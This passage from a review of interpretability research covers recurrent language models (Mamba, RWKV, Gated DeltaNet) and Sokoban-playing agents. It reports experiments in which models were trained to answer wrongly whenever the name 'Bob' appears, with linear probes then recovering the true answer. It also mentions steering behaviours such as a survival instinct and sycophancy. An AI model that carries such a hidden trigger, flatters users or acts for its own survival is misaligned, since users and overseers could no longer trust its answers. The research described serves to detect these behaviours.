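- For a magnitude code, it uses the same key every time. Values of 1, 0.286, 0.103 and 0.039 for $\beta_t$ give the same write weights as they do in a GRU. The position would have to come from a lower layer, because $\beta_t$ can't depend on the state.
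- For a running total, a Mamba-2 head can add each write to the state without decay. The earlier two-unit example of a line attractor was also linear.

Recurrent weights can maintain two separate stable values only if the update is non-linear. For a constant input, a linear update has no fixed points, exactly one, or a continuous line or larger continuous set of them, but never two isolated ones. A linear layer can store 1 or −1, but it does not correct the stored value after a small disturbance.

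The earlier quotation latch, which flipped between 1 and −1, wouldn't work in Gated DeltaNet either. The network would multiply both old values by the same number between 0 and 1 and then add the same amount to each, so the update could never turn 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. A stack of layers may get around this, because there are non-linear steps between them.

### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

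*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists how recurrent states store and update information as a question that studies of transformers have not addressed. Some tools from those studies work on recurrent models, but mainly outside the recurrent state.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three transformer interpretability methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model. In the first, steering, the researchers averaged the difference in a model's activity between answers that showed some behaviour, such as a survival instinct, and answers that didn't, then added this average to the vector that passes from layer to layer. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar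 size. It had little or no effect on some behaviours, including sycophancy.

Steering also worked on the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. A single addition can last because the state update is linear, so the added part stays until later steps shrink or erase it. Steering the state and the layer outputs together had only slightly more effect than steering just one. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because a change in the layer outputs already affects the state.

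The second tool was the tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained for each layer to turn that layer's output into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

For the third test, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted linear probes on easy questions with the name "Alice", where the models answered correctly, and tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob". A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe could therefore often recover the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one.

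The tuned lens and the probes use only what a layer passes upwards, so they don't show where anything is stored in the recurrent state. Steering changes the state, but shows only that the average difference affects the output, not how the state stores individual items. The researchers did not try methods that trace a computation through the network's parts.

### Replacing single writes with learned atoms

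In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) studied the recurrent state itself, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Young used a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rebuild each recorded state as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a fixed dictionary. Each atom has the same form as what the layer writes to its state, a key-like vector multiplied by a value-like vector. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, such an atom takes 256 numbers, while an unrestricted one would take 16,384.

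Young trained the autoencoder on states from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. In the main head studied, 316 of the 2,048 atoms remained in use. One was active on punctuation next to list numbers, and another on fragments of newly introduced names.

The replacement test checks whether an atom can do the work of a real write:

1. At a token where the autoencoder uses at least one atom, take the atom with the largest coefficient.
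2. Remove the model's own write from the state and insert the atom, scaled by its coefficient.
3. Let the model continue, and measure how far its final output probabilities move from the original ones (the KL divergence, where 0 means no change).
4. Repeat with no write at all, and then with a random atom at the same strength.

In the Qwen model, the learned atom caused a smaller change than deleting the write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The table gives the results for each layer, followed by a similar test on Mamba-2 with 2,500 positions:

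| Layer tested | Median change, learned atom | Median change, no write | Median change, random atom | Atom better than no write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The random atoms did worse than no write, so the content of the atom matters. But doing better than no write is a low standard, since in layer 1 the change with a learned atom was still 73% as large as the change with no write. Young also gives medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms, which are hard to reconcile with the figures in the table.

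Because the update is linear, we can also estimate how a small extra write affects a later prediction. If the write is $\varepsilon\,p\,r^\top$, with $p$ as its key part and $r$ as its value part, the change in a token's score is roughly

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,G\,(p \cdot q_t)(r \cdot e)$$

Here $G$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ gates since the write, $q_t$ is the current query, and $e$ is the direction among the head's values that favours the token. The notation is adapted to match the update above. The formula omits erasure by later writes, so it works best when $p$ is nearly at right angles to the later keys. It needs no fitting because every quantity comes from running the model once.

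For eight atoms, the formula predicted the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. In a broader test of 2,000 trials, Young used it to choose a direction that should make a given token more likely. The token's score moved the right way 84.6% of the time, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.06.

Stronger edits could change the text the model wrote. Young wrote the chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write. In the 300 cases where the model had initially ranked the token between 100th and 1,000th, the share in which it appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. Over all 1,200 cases, which included other kinds of token, the share rose from 8.3% to 25%, which implies that the edit never succeeded in the other 900.

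Some results also cast doubt on whether atoms have to match the form of the write. For Gated DeltaNet, Young trained an ordinary autoencoder and reduced its patterns to that form afterwards. They did as well as the matched atoms (91.4% against 91.3%), but on Mamba-2 the matched atoms did better (82.9% against 76.3%). Atoms that closely resembled real writes were no better as replacements than atoms that didn't. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point, fewer than 1% of the atoms matched those from the first run. The atoms are therefore one usable description of the state, and there's little reason to think the model stores information in exactly these units.

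The method also failed in several tests. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, although the autoencoder rebuilt the states more accurately than it had for the smaller model. The formula had a negative $R^2$ on both this model and Mamba-2, meaning its predictions were worse than always predicting the average. The text edits had no effect on Mamba-2. In one comparison on RWKV-7, the atoms beat deletion only 45% of the time, which doesn't fit Young's conclusion that they generally beat deletion on that model.

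### Plans in agents that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Researchers have studied agents that use a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 and that learned the game by trial and error. Each agent has three convolutional LSTM layers, each applied three times per move. The layers have the usual gates, but every square of the board has its own small state vector, and its gates also depend on the neighbouring squares. Each layer has 32 channels, and a channel is one entry of the hidden state across all squares.

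*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes and interventions to show that a model-free reinforcement learning agent forms plans internally and acts on them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this on difficult levels. They trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probes predicted at least 90% of the box moves 50 steps ahead.

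The researchers then changed the state just enough for the probe to indicate a different direction. The agent followed the new direction 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without obviously trapping the box. A similar probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3 out of 100 for prediction, compared with 86.4 for the box probe. Edits based on the movement probe worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% with three attempts, so much of the information it read had little effect on the agent's behaviour.

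Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later gave a simpler account of the plan in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden states by hand and found that 59 represent paths on the board. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. They tested these labels in two ways.

First, they erased the memory of selected channels by setting the channels' previous values to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 random path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

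Second, they edited the channels directly to make the agent choose a different move:

| Part of the plan | Edit based on a probe | Edit of the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain their lower scores. Edits to the channels for the agent's next action worked about 99% of the time, but those channels lie close to the output and store little of the longer plan.

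Two boxes may need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores these moves in separate short-term and long-term channels. The long-term channel holds the later move, which transfers to the short-term channel once the first box has passed. This resembles the separate subspaces in large GRUs, except that the network does not need to encode the location on the board separately, because each square already has its own state.

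The plan also depends on the non-linear update. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square until only the strongest remains active. On a level with two equally good paths, the network normally settled on one, but when the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both sets of channels stayed active. They analysed one network in detail and found the same kinds of channels and connections in four others.

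### Whether these systems use magnitude codes

None of these studies looked for or reported a magnitude code in Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, RWKV or the Sokoban agents. Csordás and colleagues studied GRUs partly to understand the newer recurrent layers better, but they experimented only on GRUs. In the Sokoban agents, the size of a value determines the choice between competing moves, while the order of moves through a square depends on separate channels.

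Analysis with a sparse autoencoder could miss a magnitude code. If a layer stored the sequence D F K by giving its tokens sizes of 1, 0.4 and 0.16, the autoencoder might use one atom for each token, with those sizes as coefficients. A researcher who only listed the active atoms would find all three tokens but not their order.

The repeat task would be a natural test, but the state would have to be small. A head with 128-dimensional keys, like those in Young's study, has room for 128 keys at right angles, so it could easily store nine tokens separately. With a single head and four-dimensional keys, at least some of the nine tokens would have to share directions. Researchers could then compare the magnitude edit with swaps of separate subspaces, as they did for the small GRUs.
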